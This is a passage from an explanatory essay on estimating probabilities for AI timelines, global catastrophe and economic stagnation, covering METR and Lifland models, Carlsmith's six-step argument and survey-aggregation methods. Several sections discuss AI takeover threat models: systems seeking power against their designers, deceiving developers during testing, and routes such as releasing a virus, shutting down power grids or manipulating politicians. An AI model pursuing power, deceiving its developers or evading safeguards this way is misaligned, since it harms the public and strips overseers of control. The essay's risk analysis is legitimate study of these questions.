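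Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last. In the group's model, changing only the assumption about doublings can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

In August 2026 the group added a second method, which it prefers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

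The evidence for today's uplift is poor. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in a survey, which may well be too high. With Kokotajlo's other figures, an uplift of 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 moves it back to spring 2030. An uplift that starts at 2 but doubles every 10 months instead of every 5 also gives 2030. These dates are close together for a forecast covering the century, but they depend on the trend continuing, and a trend that levelled off would give no date.

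METR's simpler model, by Thomas Kwa, makes more cautious assumptions. AI never automates the whole of AI research, and human work on the remaining tasks always limits the speed. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the speed-up in labour is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

The speed-up is twofold at 50% automation and 100-fold at 99%. Kwa assumes that automation was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and software improve. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. That date depends most on how quickly new software improvements become harder to find and how much improvement it takes to automate more tasks. Both have to be unfavourable to push the date beyond 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

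Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses" and spent about 15 hours on the project. He also doubts that anyone could test the model on past data, since AI automated so little AI research before 2025. The model is useful mainly because it shows that a fairly early date doesn't require the most aggressive assumptions, such as AI automating every research task.

### How much AI research AI does now

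All these models depend on AI speeding up its own development, and by late 2026 there was direct evidence about this. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own AI models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence, because outsiders made it with access to the company's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. When it included models from all developers, its estimate from benchmark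 scores fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check how METR weighed it.

The assessment had a large effect on forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

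These dates deserve less weight than their agreement suggests, because several of the methods rely on the same few months of data from one company. An observation that a model gave less than a 4% chance is also evidence that something is wrong with the model, and the group could not firmly establish what. Keeping only the runs that match the observation yields an earlier date but doesn't fix the model. But the model's mistake was to expect too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds the same mistake in most forecasts of the previous 18 months.

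### Estimates in late 2026

Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

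| Source and date | What arrives | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | Median of 2032 |

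The rows measure different things. AI that beats the top experts at virtually everything would easily qualify as Minimal AGI, so a forecaster who gives such AI a 50% chance before 2028 must give Minimal AGI at least a 50% chance by then. Legg and Hassabis know more than most people about unreleased systems, but they also work for a company that benefits when investors expect AGI soon. A reader can't tell from either fact how far to move their estimates.

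The condition in the third row also matters to a planner, who needs a probability that includes the chance of a slowdown. Suppose an analyst gives such AI 50% before 2028 without a slowdown and 5% with one, and thinks a slowdown 20% likely. The rule of total probability gives:

(0.8 × 0.50) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.41

### What the starting figure is still worth

The estimates in the table are far above the 2.6% or 12% that come from counting years of failure. Although the models behind them are speculative, an analyst should not simply average the two, because counting is a substitute for examining the state of the technology. If an analyst knows only that a bridge has been under construction for 70 months, they can apply Laplace's rule to its completion. Once they can see that the two halves are a few metres apart, they should mostly ignore the 70 months. Many of AI's failed years are also weak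 evidence about the next ten, because researchers in 1975 had a minute fraction of today's computing power.

The table uses Bayes' rule to show how much the result still depends on the starting figure. It gives the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 for two analysts, one starting at 2.6% and the other at 12%. The left column is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable today's evidence is if AGI arrives by then than if it does not.

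| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 21% | 58% |
| 100 | 73% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 99% |

A ratio of 100 or more is easier to defend than it may sound. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, AGI takes more than another century in about four in five of the futures where it hasn't arrived by 2036. If AGI were that far away, it would be very surprising for AI to already lead a quarter of one company's AI research. A sceptic could reply that AI might quickly gain most of the abilities needed for AGI, then stall for decades on the last few, and that we would see much the same evidence today if so. That is a reasonable argument for a lower ratio, but it is about AI systems, and the count of failed years adds almost nothing to it.

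Direct evidence should be able to raise a probability as well as lower it. In 2021, Davidson thought his framework's near-term probabilities were too high because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. An analyst who accepted that downward correction should also accept an upward one now that direct evidence supports it.

### Separate numbers for capability and the economy

Direct evidence has changed estimates of AI's future capabilities much more than estimates of its economic effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a technical capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both estimates are old and the wording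 of the questions explains part of the gap, but many respondents clearly did not think that such machines would quickly lead to full automation.

Davidson kept the two judgements separate when he estimated a 10% chance of explosive growth. He gave human-level AI more than a 30% chance of arriving in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and explosive growth more than a one-in-three chance if AI arrived in time. Multiplying the lower limits gives 10%. If later evidence raised the first probability to 90% and left the second unchanged, the result would be 30%. Raising the first from 90% to 99% would add only 3 more points, while doubling the second would double the result.

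For an analyst who already thinks AGI is very likely this century, further news about AI's abilities matters little to the economic forecast, and evidence about bottlenecks, laws and how quickly firms adopt AI matters much more. If AGI arrives early, though, the probability that it transforms the economy this century should be somewhat higher, because obstacles that could last ten years might not last seventy.

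The invented figures below also separate transformative AI, meaning AI that brings change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, from a growth take-off. They leave out the smaller chance that AI short of AGI would be transformative.

| Estimate, for this century | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 95% | 80% |
| The economy changes as much as in the Industrial Revolution, if AGI arrives | 80% | 50% |
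| Growth passes 15% in some year, if AGI arrives | 40% | 10% |
| Overall probability of transformative AI | 76% | 40% |
| Overall probability that growth takes off | 38% | 8% |

A and B differ by only 15 points on whether AGI will arrive. They disagree mostly about how the economy would respond. If A announced 95% and B announced 8%, though, they would seem to hold opposite views about the future of AI.

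## Setting a probability for global catastrophe

Wars, plagues and eruptions have killed large numbers of people many times, so for some catastrophes an analyst can start from the historical record. That record contains no engineered pandemics or AI takeovers, so the analyst has to estimate their probabilities by argument.

### Risks with a record

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. One way to build a base rate for catastrophe is to count the events in the last twenty centuries that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, the threshold from the list of futures above.

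Past cases are hard to count. MacAskill cites a popular estimate that Genghis Khan's conquests killed more than 10% of the people then alive, compared with 2.6% for the Second World War. He names two Chinese conflicts that may also have been the deadliest war relative to population, the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century and the wars of 184 to 280. The Black Death may also have killed a tenth of humanity. None of these is a clear case. Genghis Khan's conquests took about twenty years and the wars of 184 to 280 almost a century, so they probably fail the five-year test even if the death tolls are right. The tolls are also very uncertain, and historians often base them on equally crude estimates of the world's population.

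A count of one gives a base rate of 5% a century, or about 3.7% for the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. A count of two gives 10% a century and 7.5% by 2100. If the count is zero, Laplace's rule would give 1/22, or 4.5%, for the next century, rather than zero. An analyst who instead began the record in 1200, just before the Mongol conquests, could find two events in eight centuries and report a base rate of 25%. Analysts should choose the start date for some reason other than the events it brings in.

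The analyst then has to adjust for how this century differs from the previous twenty. Vaccines and clean water make a natural pandemic less deadly, while air travel spreads it faster. Wars between great powers may have become rarer, but the next one could involve thousands of nuclear weapons.

The record of nuclear weapons themselves is short, with only 81 years since the last nuclear attack in August 1945. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the probability of going that long without one would be 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 92%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Yet 1% a year gives a 52% chance of nuclear war by 2100, while 0.1% gives 7%. The record is too short to show which figure is closer, so the analyst has to look at other evidence, such as past false alarms and how leaders behaved in crises. The analyst also needs a separate estimate of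 how likely a nuclear war would be to kill a tenth of humanity.

Natural disasters have a much longer record because they leave traces in rock. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, which is about one chance in a million per century. No reasonable adjustment to that figure would make such impacts a large part of the total probability of global catastrophe.

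### What humanity's survival shows

Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the probability of lasting this long would be about one in ten trillion. At 0.1%, it would be 5%. The natural risk of extinction therefore seems to be well below 0.1% a century.

This reasoning is flawed because nobody could have recorded the opposite result. Imagine a million planets, each with an intelligent species that faces a high risk of extinction every century. After 3,000 centuries almost all of the species are extinct, but the few that remain all have an unbroken record of survival. Some philosophers conclude that a species' own survival is no evidence about the risk it faced, since anyone able to check will find that they survived. Others reply that a low risk makes it more likely that anyone is there to check,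 so survival is still some evidence that the risk was low.

An analyst can mostly avoid the dispute by using records that don't depend on human survival. Other mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of around 0.01% a century. Craters on the Moon record asteroid impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived them, and they also suggest that the natural risk is small. The flaw matters much less for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the survivors can record it.

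People had no engineered viruses or advanced AI in humanity's first 2,999 centuries, so surviving those centuries is almost no evidence that we can survive new dangers like these.

### An AI catastrophe in six steps

Where there is no record, an analyst can use decomposition: split a question into steps or causes, estimate each, and combine the results. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in 2021. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research and military strategy. These systems also make plans, and use a model of the world accurate enough to predict what power would let them do. Carlsmith listed six things that would have to happen for such systems to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming all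 the earlier ones had happened.

In 2022, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the timelines updates in the previous section, assigned his own probabilities to the same six steps, with 2100 as the end date.

| Step, supposing that the earlier ones happen | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% |
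| Systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 35% |

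Because each probability is conditional on the steps before it, the probability of all six is simply their product. For Lifland:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.35

Lifland first published 40% because he had multiplied the six inputs wrongly. When he found the mistake, he corrected the result and left the inputs unchanged. An analyst attached to the 40% could easily have raised a couple of inputs by a few points to get it back, and nobody would have thought the new inputs strange.

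The two totals differ by a factor of almost seven, and more than half of that factor comes from the third and fifth steps. On the third step, Carlsmith thought it quite possible that developers could train out most tendencies to seize power by the time they could build such systems. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the systems were deceiving their developers. Lifland thought that controlling something much more capable than yourself would be very hard, and he saw little in existing research to suggest otherwise.

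On the fifth step, they disagreed about what happens after a disaster. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control, and Carlsmith thought the world might respond effectively at that point. Lifland thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to take over. This disagreement is useful to identify because evidence could bear on it. If AI systems cause a series of steadily larger accidents and governments respond to each one, that will support Carlsmith's lower figure.

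Neither Carlsmith nor Lifland thought his total was precise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Lifland could imagine ending up anywhere from 10% to 90% after more thought. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10% but did not give new numbers for the steps.

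The first step needs updating again. If an analyst now thinks such systems are 95% likely, Carlsmith's other figures give 7.5% instead of 5%. But those figures should change too. Carlsmith was encouraged by the thought that researchers had fifty years to work on the problem, so if the systems arrive in the next few years, the third step becomes more likely.

### Too many steps

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should not estimate probabilities this way. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, which comes to about 2% for all six. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump went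 on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and thinks it has three sources. People don't adjust their estimates for later steps enough when they suppose that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has won the first four contests is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the fifth should be much higher. People also forget that the outcome may be reachable in other ways that skip some steps. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely.

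The last effect can be very large. If each of six steps really has a probability of 90%, the outcome has a probability of 53%. Someone who cautiously says 80% for each step gets 26%, and someone who says 70% gets 12%. Underestimates that look small at each step can therefore make an outcome that is more likely than not look improbable.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he had made his probabilities conditional and had looked for alternative routes but found no likely ones. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter added that the best forecasters in a large tournament had used the method all the time.

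Kaufman's argument is stronger, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and the mistakes are all in the inputs. Calling the method a fallacy also lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it. But the mistakes Yudkowsky describes are common, and anyone who uses the method should check for them.

Carlsmith warned that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two to the total for this reason. He also checked his estimate by redoing the argument in three steps, with 65% for the systems becoming possible, 35% for the difficulty of making them safe, and 20% for everything after that. The product is again about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he already knew the six-step result and, as he admitted, was used to thinking in terms of those steps. Asking someone who had never seen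 the longer version would be a better test.

Another check is to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the same method. Suppose an analyst lists six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, gives each 80%, and gets a 26% chance of catastrophe. The analyst then lists six things that must all go right to avoid one, gives each 80%, and gets a 26% chance of avoiding it. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 52%, so at least one of the lists must contain probabilities that are too low or steps that aren't necessary.

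### Too many routes

An analyst can also push a risk up by listing ways for it to happen. Suppose someone names ten ways in which an AI system might take over, such as releasing a virus, shutting down power grids or manipulating politicians, and gives each a 20% chance. Adding them gives 200%, which is impossible. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

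The ten routes to an AI takeover are not independent, because they all need an AI system that seeks power and can get past its safeguards. If there is a 20% chance that such a system will exist, and it would succeed by one route or another, the total probability of a takeover is 20%. Naming more routes doesn't raise that probability, though it may well make a takeover feel more likely, as Tversky and Koehler's work on unpacking would predict.

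The same problem comes up when combining separate causes of catastrophe. If the causes are independent, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined risk is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

However the risks are related, their combined probability can't be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum. For small risks, the sum is usually close enough. With probabilities of 3%, 4% and 5%, for example, the sum is 12%, and the formula for independent risks gives 11.5%. Causes can overlap, so a forecaster must count a billion deaths from an AI-engineered virus under either AI or pandemics, not both.

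When several dangers share a cause, it is better to estimate each one both with and without that cause. MacAskill thinks most of the risk this century comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Suppose an analyst gives a great-power war a 25% chance by 2100 and makes these invented estimates of the chance that each danger kills a tenth of humanity.

| Cause | If there is a great-power war | If there is not |
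|---|---|---|
| The fighting itself | 12% | 0% |
| A pandemic, natural or engineered | 6% | 3% |
| AI | 10% | 4% |
| At least one of these | 26% | 7% |

The last row uses the formula for independent causes within each column. The overall risk is then (0.25 × 0.26) + (0.75 × 0.07), or about 12%. More than half of it comes from the futures with a war, though the fighting itself accounts for only 3 percentage points. A plain list of causes would not have shown this, and a reader might have underestimated the importance of preventing war.

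### Averaging over uncertainty

Many people are unsure which of several very different accounts of a risk is correct. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that AI will be hard to control, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and that it will be easy, in which case the risk is 0.1%. The rule of total probability gives:

(0.5 × 0.50) + (0.5 × 0.001) = 0.25

This is the arithmetic mean of the two risks. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is only 2.2%. It is the wrong answer here, though it may seem a sensible compromise between two numbers so far apart. If there were 1,000 worlds like ours, half of each kind, about 250 of them would suffer a catastrophe, but an analyst who used the geometric mean would expect 22.

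The geometric mean also breaks the rules of probability. Applied to the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the same two cases, it gives 71%. This and the 2.2% chance of catastrophe should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 73%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds fixes this problem, but it still gives only a 3.1% chance of catastrophe.

"Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay, shows how much this choice can matter. Its author asked 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps, supposing that somebody builds AGI. The author then picked one person's answer at random separately for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of the odds gave a risk of 1.6%. The essay concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

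The same survey gives very different answers when someone combines it in other ways.

| How the answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe, if somebody builds AGI |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.6% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

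Critics objected to both changes that bring 17.3% down to 1.6%. They objected to the geometric mean for the reason given above, and to mixing because each person's answers tend to be correlated. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99% to each. The optimist's overall risk is one in a million and the pessimist's is 94%, so someone who thinks each equally likely to be right should say 47%. If the answers are mixed at random, nearly every combination includes at least one of the optimist's 10% figures, and the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%. Mixing assumes that learning the pessimist was right about one step gives no reason to trust the pessimist on the next.

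The author replied that the survey answers were not very strongly correlated, and that some of the correlation might reflect temperament more than knowledge. That is a fair reason to accept some mixing. A figure between 9.6% and 17.3% would be defensible on this evidence, but the 1.6% is not. The author also conceded that there was no firm reason to prefer the geometric mean, and cared more about the spread of the results than about any average.

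The essay borrowed its method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no signs of alien civilisations, a question the method suits better than it suits AI risk. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of seeing none. The average number is misleading there because the question is about the probability of seeing none. For AI risk, the quantities being averaged are already probabilities, and their arithmetic mean answers the question.

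The essay is right that the spread matters for deciding what to study. Two analysts might both put the risk at 25%, one because she is torn between accounts that imply 50% and 0.1%, and the other because he is confident in that figure. They should give the same odds today, but the first has much more to gain from research into which account is correct.

### Ord, MacAskill and Thorstad

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known overall estimate in his 2020 book The Precipice, where he put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. His estimates for individual risks included one in ten for AI, the highest, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and about one in ten thousand for natural disasters.

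MacAskill, a colleague of Ord's who describes their worldviews as very similar, gives much lower numbers. He puts an AI takeover at about 3% and the end of civilisation from all other causes at between 0.1% and 1%, so his total is at most about 4%, compared with Ord's 17%. Part of the gap comes from their definitions, because Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which would include a permanent tyranny, while MacAskill treats the permanent lock-in of values separately. He gives lock-in a more than 10% chance this century. Not every lock-in would be bad, but he worries more about bad values becoming permanent than about an AI takeover.

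MacAskill gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe that kills billions, but at most a 1% chance to civilisation ending without an AI takeover. This implies that he expects humanity to recover from at least nine in ten non-AI disasters on that scale, unless AI takeovers account for much of the 10%. He puts the chance of a fall to preindustrial technology at around 1%, and thinks that even then humanity would have at least a 95% chance of recovering with the natural resources we have now.

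His 3% for AI is harder to defend today. He gave a 30% chance to faster growth, perhaps driven by AI. If transformative AI had about the same chance, his 3% implies that roughly one transformation in ten would end in a takeover. Someone who kept that ratio but now thought transformative AI 76% likely, like analyst A in the previous section, would have to put the chance of an AI takeover at almost 8%.

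The philosopher David Thorstad argues that even the lower estimates in this field tend to be inflated. He thinks a claim as large as Ord's needs detailed evidence, and that the estimates fall when someone examines closely how a given danger would kill everyone. Climate change is his clearest example, because scientists have studied it thoroughly. Ord gave it a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and Thorstad finds no credible account of how the risk could be nearly that high. He makes a similar case about engineered pandemics, since killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people. On AI, he objects that Carlsmith gives too little support for a claim his argument depends on, that capable systems will tend to seek power over humans.

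Carlsmith himself gives two more reasons for doubt. He writes that his story feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also says that the people he discusses these issues with are heavily selected for being worried about them. People who find the arguments unconvincing mostly work on something else, so a reader who consults only specialists will hear estimates that are too high. But specialists who are afraid of sounding alarmist may publish the low end of what they believe.

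One reply to Thorstad is that a weak argument for a high probability does not justify a very low one. If AGI is 90% likely this century, a takeover risk below 0.1% means that takeover happens in fewer than one in 900 of the futures with AGI, and that claim needs evidence as much as Ord's one in ten does. Thorstad could fairly answer that most detailed predictions of disaster should start with a very low probability. But "AI systems more capable than humans end up in control" is much less detailed than any one story of how that happens.

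The other reply to Thorstad is that his most convincing examples barely affect the total. Removing climate change from Ord's list lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point, and halving the risk from engineered pandemics lowers it by less than two points. Cutting the AI figure from 10% to 1% would lower it from about 17% to about 8%. Thorstad's case against Ord's one in six therefore depends mainly on AI, where either side has the least evidence.

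## Setting a probability for stalled progress

Economic stagnation and an AI stall have different causes, so an analyst needs a separate estimate for each. The probability of stagnation depends mainly on how hard new ideas are to find and how many people are looking for them. The probability of an AI stall depends on whether developers can keep getting enough chips, power, data and money, and whether governments let them continue.

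### Why growth might fade

For about 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person in the richest countries has grown only at a steady rate. Davidson thinks semi-endogenous growth models explain this well. In these models research drives growth, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. They are only "semi" endogenous because they take growth in the number of researchers, which ultimately depends on population, as given. A simple version is:

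g = c × R ÷ A^d

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The exponent d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If d were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If d is above 0, g stays constant only if R grows as fast as A^d, which gives a rule for the long run:

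growth of technology = growth in the number of researchers ÷ d

By the US estimate used earlier, 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.32%, so d is about 3.1. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.3% a year. Investment in machines typically adds about half of that again, so income per person grows by 1.9% a year, close to the historical 2%.

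The table starts from that position and shows what the formula gives if growth in the number of researchers suddenly changes.

| Yearly growth in researchers | Technology growth after 25 years | After 75 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| −1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

The slowdown is gradual but fast enough to matter this century. The list of futures above defines stagnation as world output growing by less than 1% a year from 2081 to 2100. If the number of researchers and the population both stayed level from now on, output would grow by about 0.5% a year in those decades, which would count as stagnation. If both grew by 1% a year, output would grow by about 1.8% a year, which is above the threshold.

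The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured how much harder ideas have become to find. In 2020 they reported that the effective number of US researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth fell by more than 40%, so each researcher contributed about 41 times less to growth. The computer industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same rate.

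Charles Jones, one of Bloom's three co-authors, showed in 2022 that technology in such models approaches a ceiling if the population shrinks permanently. In the last row of the table, it does not exceed 1.7 times today's level, however long research continues.

This argument is strong for the next few centuries but weaker for this one. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected world population to keep rising until the 2080s, though the populations of some countries that do a lot of research, such as China and Japan, are already falling. The number of researchers can also grow faster than the population for a long time, as it did throughout the twentieth century because a growing share of people went into research. That share is still low in most of the world.

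### Whether the statistics miss progress

MacAskill applies a similar argument to a longer period. He estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed the same or fallen slightly, so research has become at least 500 times less productive. Lifland accepts the 500-fold rise in effort but doubts the statistics on growth. Many of the most talented people now work on software, and output figures barely include the benefits of free services such as search engines. New research can also take decades to affect the economy. Lifland thinks it plausible that the true rate of productivity growth has risen 5- to 50-fold.

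Most of that range is hard to believe. If productivity grew by 1% a year in the past, a 50-fold rise in that rate would mean 50% a year today, and even a 5-fold rise would double output per person every 14 years. Lifland's point about delays is better, because some of the benefits may not have arrived yet. But even if he is right about the whole range, research has become 10 to 100 times less productive. MacAskill also argues that the statistics missed more progress before 1970 than they do now, in which case correcting them would make the slowdown look worse.

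### MacAskill's 35% and Lifland's 5%

In 2022, Lifland put the probability of stagnation this century at 5%, compared with MacAskill's 35%. A group of five forecasters, including Lifland, also gave 5%, with individual estimates from 1% to 10%.

Much of the gap between the two stagnation estimates comes from different probabilities for transformative AI. Lifland reads What We Owe The Future as giving transformative AI a probability of about 33%, with 30% for faster growth and 3% for an AI takeover. Lifland's own estimate is 80%. If transformative AI rules out stagnation, the probability of stagnation is the probability that transformative AI doesn't arrive multiplied by the probability of stagnation in that case.

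| | MacAskill | Lifland | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI this century | 67% | 20% | 3.4 |
| Stagnation, if there is no transformative AI | 52% | 25% | 2.1 |
| Stagnation | 35% | 5% | 7 |

The comparison isn't exact, because MacAskill's 67% includes most of his 10% for a global catastrophe, while Lifland's 20% assumes that no catastrophe comes first. Without catastrophe, MacAskill's figure is about 60%, and stagnation makes up 58% of that. The ratios then become 3.0 and 2.3, so AI still accounts for the larger part of the gap.

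Some of the rest may come from what they mean by stagnation. MacAskill's continued-growth trajectory covers growth of 2–4% a year, and in his slower trajectory growth is "somewhat slower, tending towards stagnation". Growth of 1.5% a year would therefore seem to fall under stagnation on his list, but many people would not call it that.

The survey of economists that Davidson cites shows how much such a threshold can matter. Its participants expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and their answers fitted a bell curve well. On that curve, the probability of average growth below 1% is about 16%. MacAskill's lower limit of 2% for total output corresponds to about 1.7% per person if the population grows slowly, which raises the probability to about 36%. Raising the threshold by 0.7 points thus changes the answer by about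 as much as everything other than AI does in the comparison of MacAskill and Lifland.

MacAskill points out that if stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length is over a thousand years. Lifland estimated 600 years. Most of MacAskill's figure comes from the 10% chance, so someone can accept his 35% probability of stagnation this century and still reject the claim that stagnation would probably last for millennia.

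### What later progress in AI changes

Progress in AI since 2022 supports Lifland on the larger part of the gap. The next table combines each of their estimates for a world without transformative AI with several probabilities that such AI arrives. The 40% and 76% come from the invented analysts B and A, respectively, in the section on transformative AI.

| Probability of transformative AI | Stagnation, using MacAskill's 52% | Stagnation, using Lifland's 25% |
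|---|---|---|
| 33% | 35% | 17% |
| 40% | 31% | 15% |
| 76% | 12% | 6% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% |

An analyst who agrees with MacAskill about everything except AI could therefore reasonably put the probability of stagnation at 12% today. Someone who still says 35% must think either that transformative AI is unlikely or that most futures without it end in stagnation.

News about AI gives no information about birth rates or the accuracy of output statistics. It also has little bearing on Lifland's other reason for optimism, that some countries would turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement if growth began to fade. That remedy would be slow, since the first children born under a programme started in 2060 would not begin research careers until about 2085.

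But AI does affect the 52% and the 25%. In two-thirds of analyst B's futures without transformative AI, AGI exists but hasn't changed the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AI systems could do research in those futures, so a shortage of people would no longer limit the supply of ideas, which is a reason to lower both figures. In the other third, AGI never arrives, even though AI was improving quickly in 2026. Something must have gone badly wrong for developers, perhaps a war, a ban or a collapse in investment, and some of those events would hurt the rest of the economy too.

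AI that helps researchers but never gets better would only delay stagnation. In the growth formula, a one-time doubling of the number of researchers raises the level of technology by about 25% in the long run, after which growth fades as before. AI would have to keep doing more research to prevent stagnation, either because the systems improve or because companies run ever more copies of them.

### What could stall AI

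In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) compare an AI stall to the history of passenger aircraft. Aircraft speeds rose sharply between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. AI may have a similar barrier. Larger models have so far been predictably better, but this is only a pattern in past data and could end. Developers have also made progress by training models to reason. This works best in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and the gains may not carry over to messier work.

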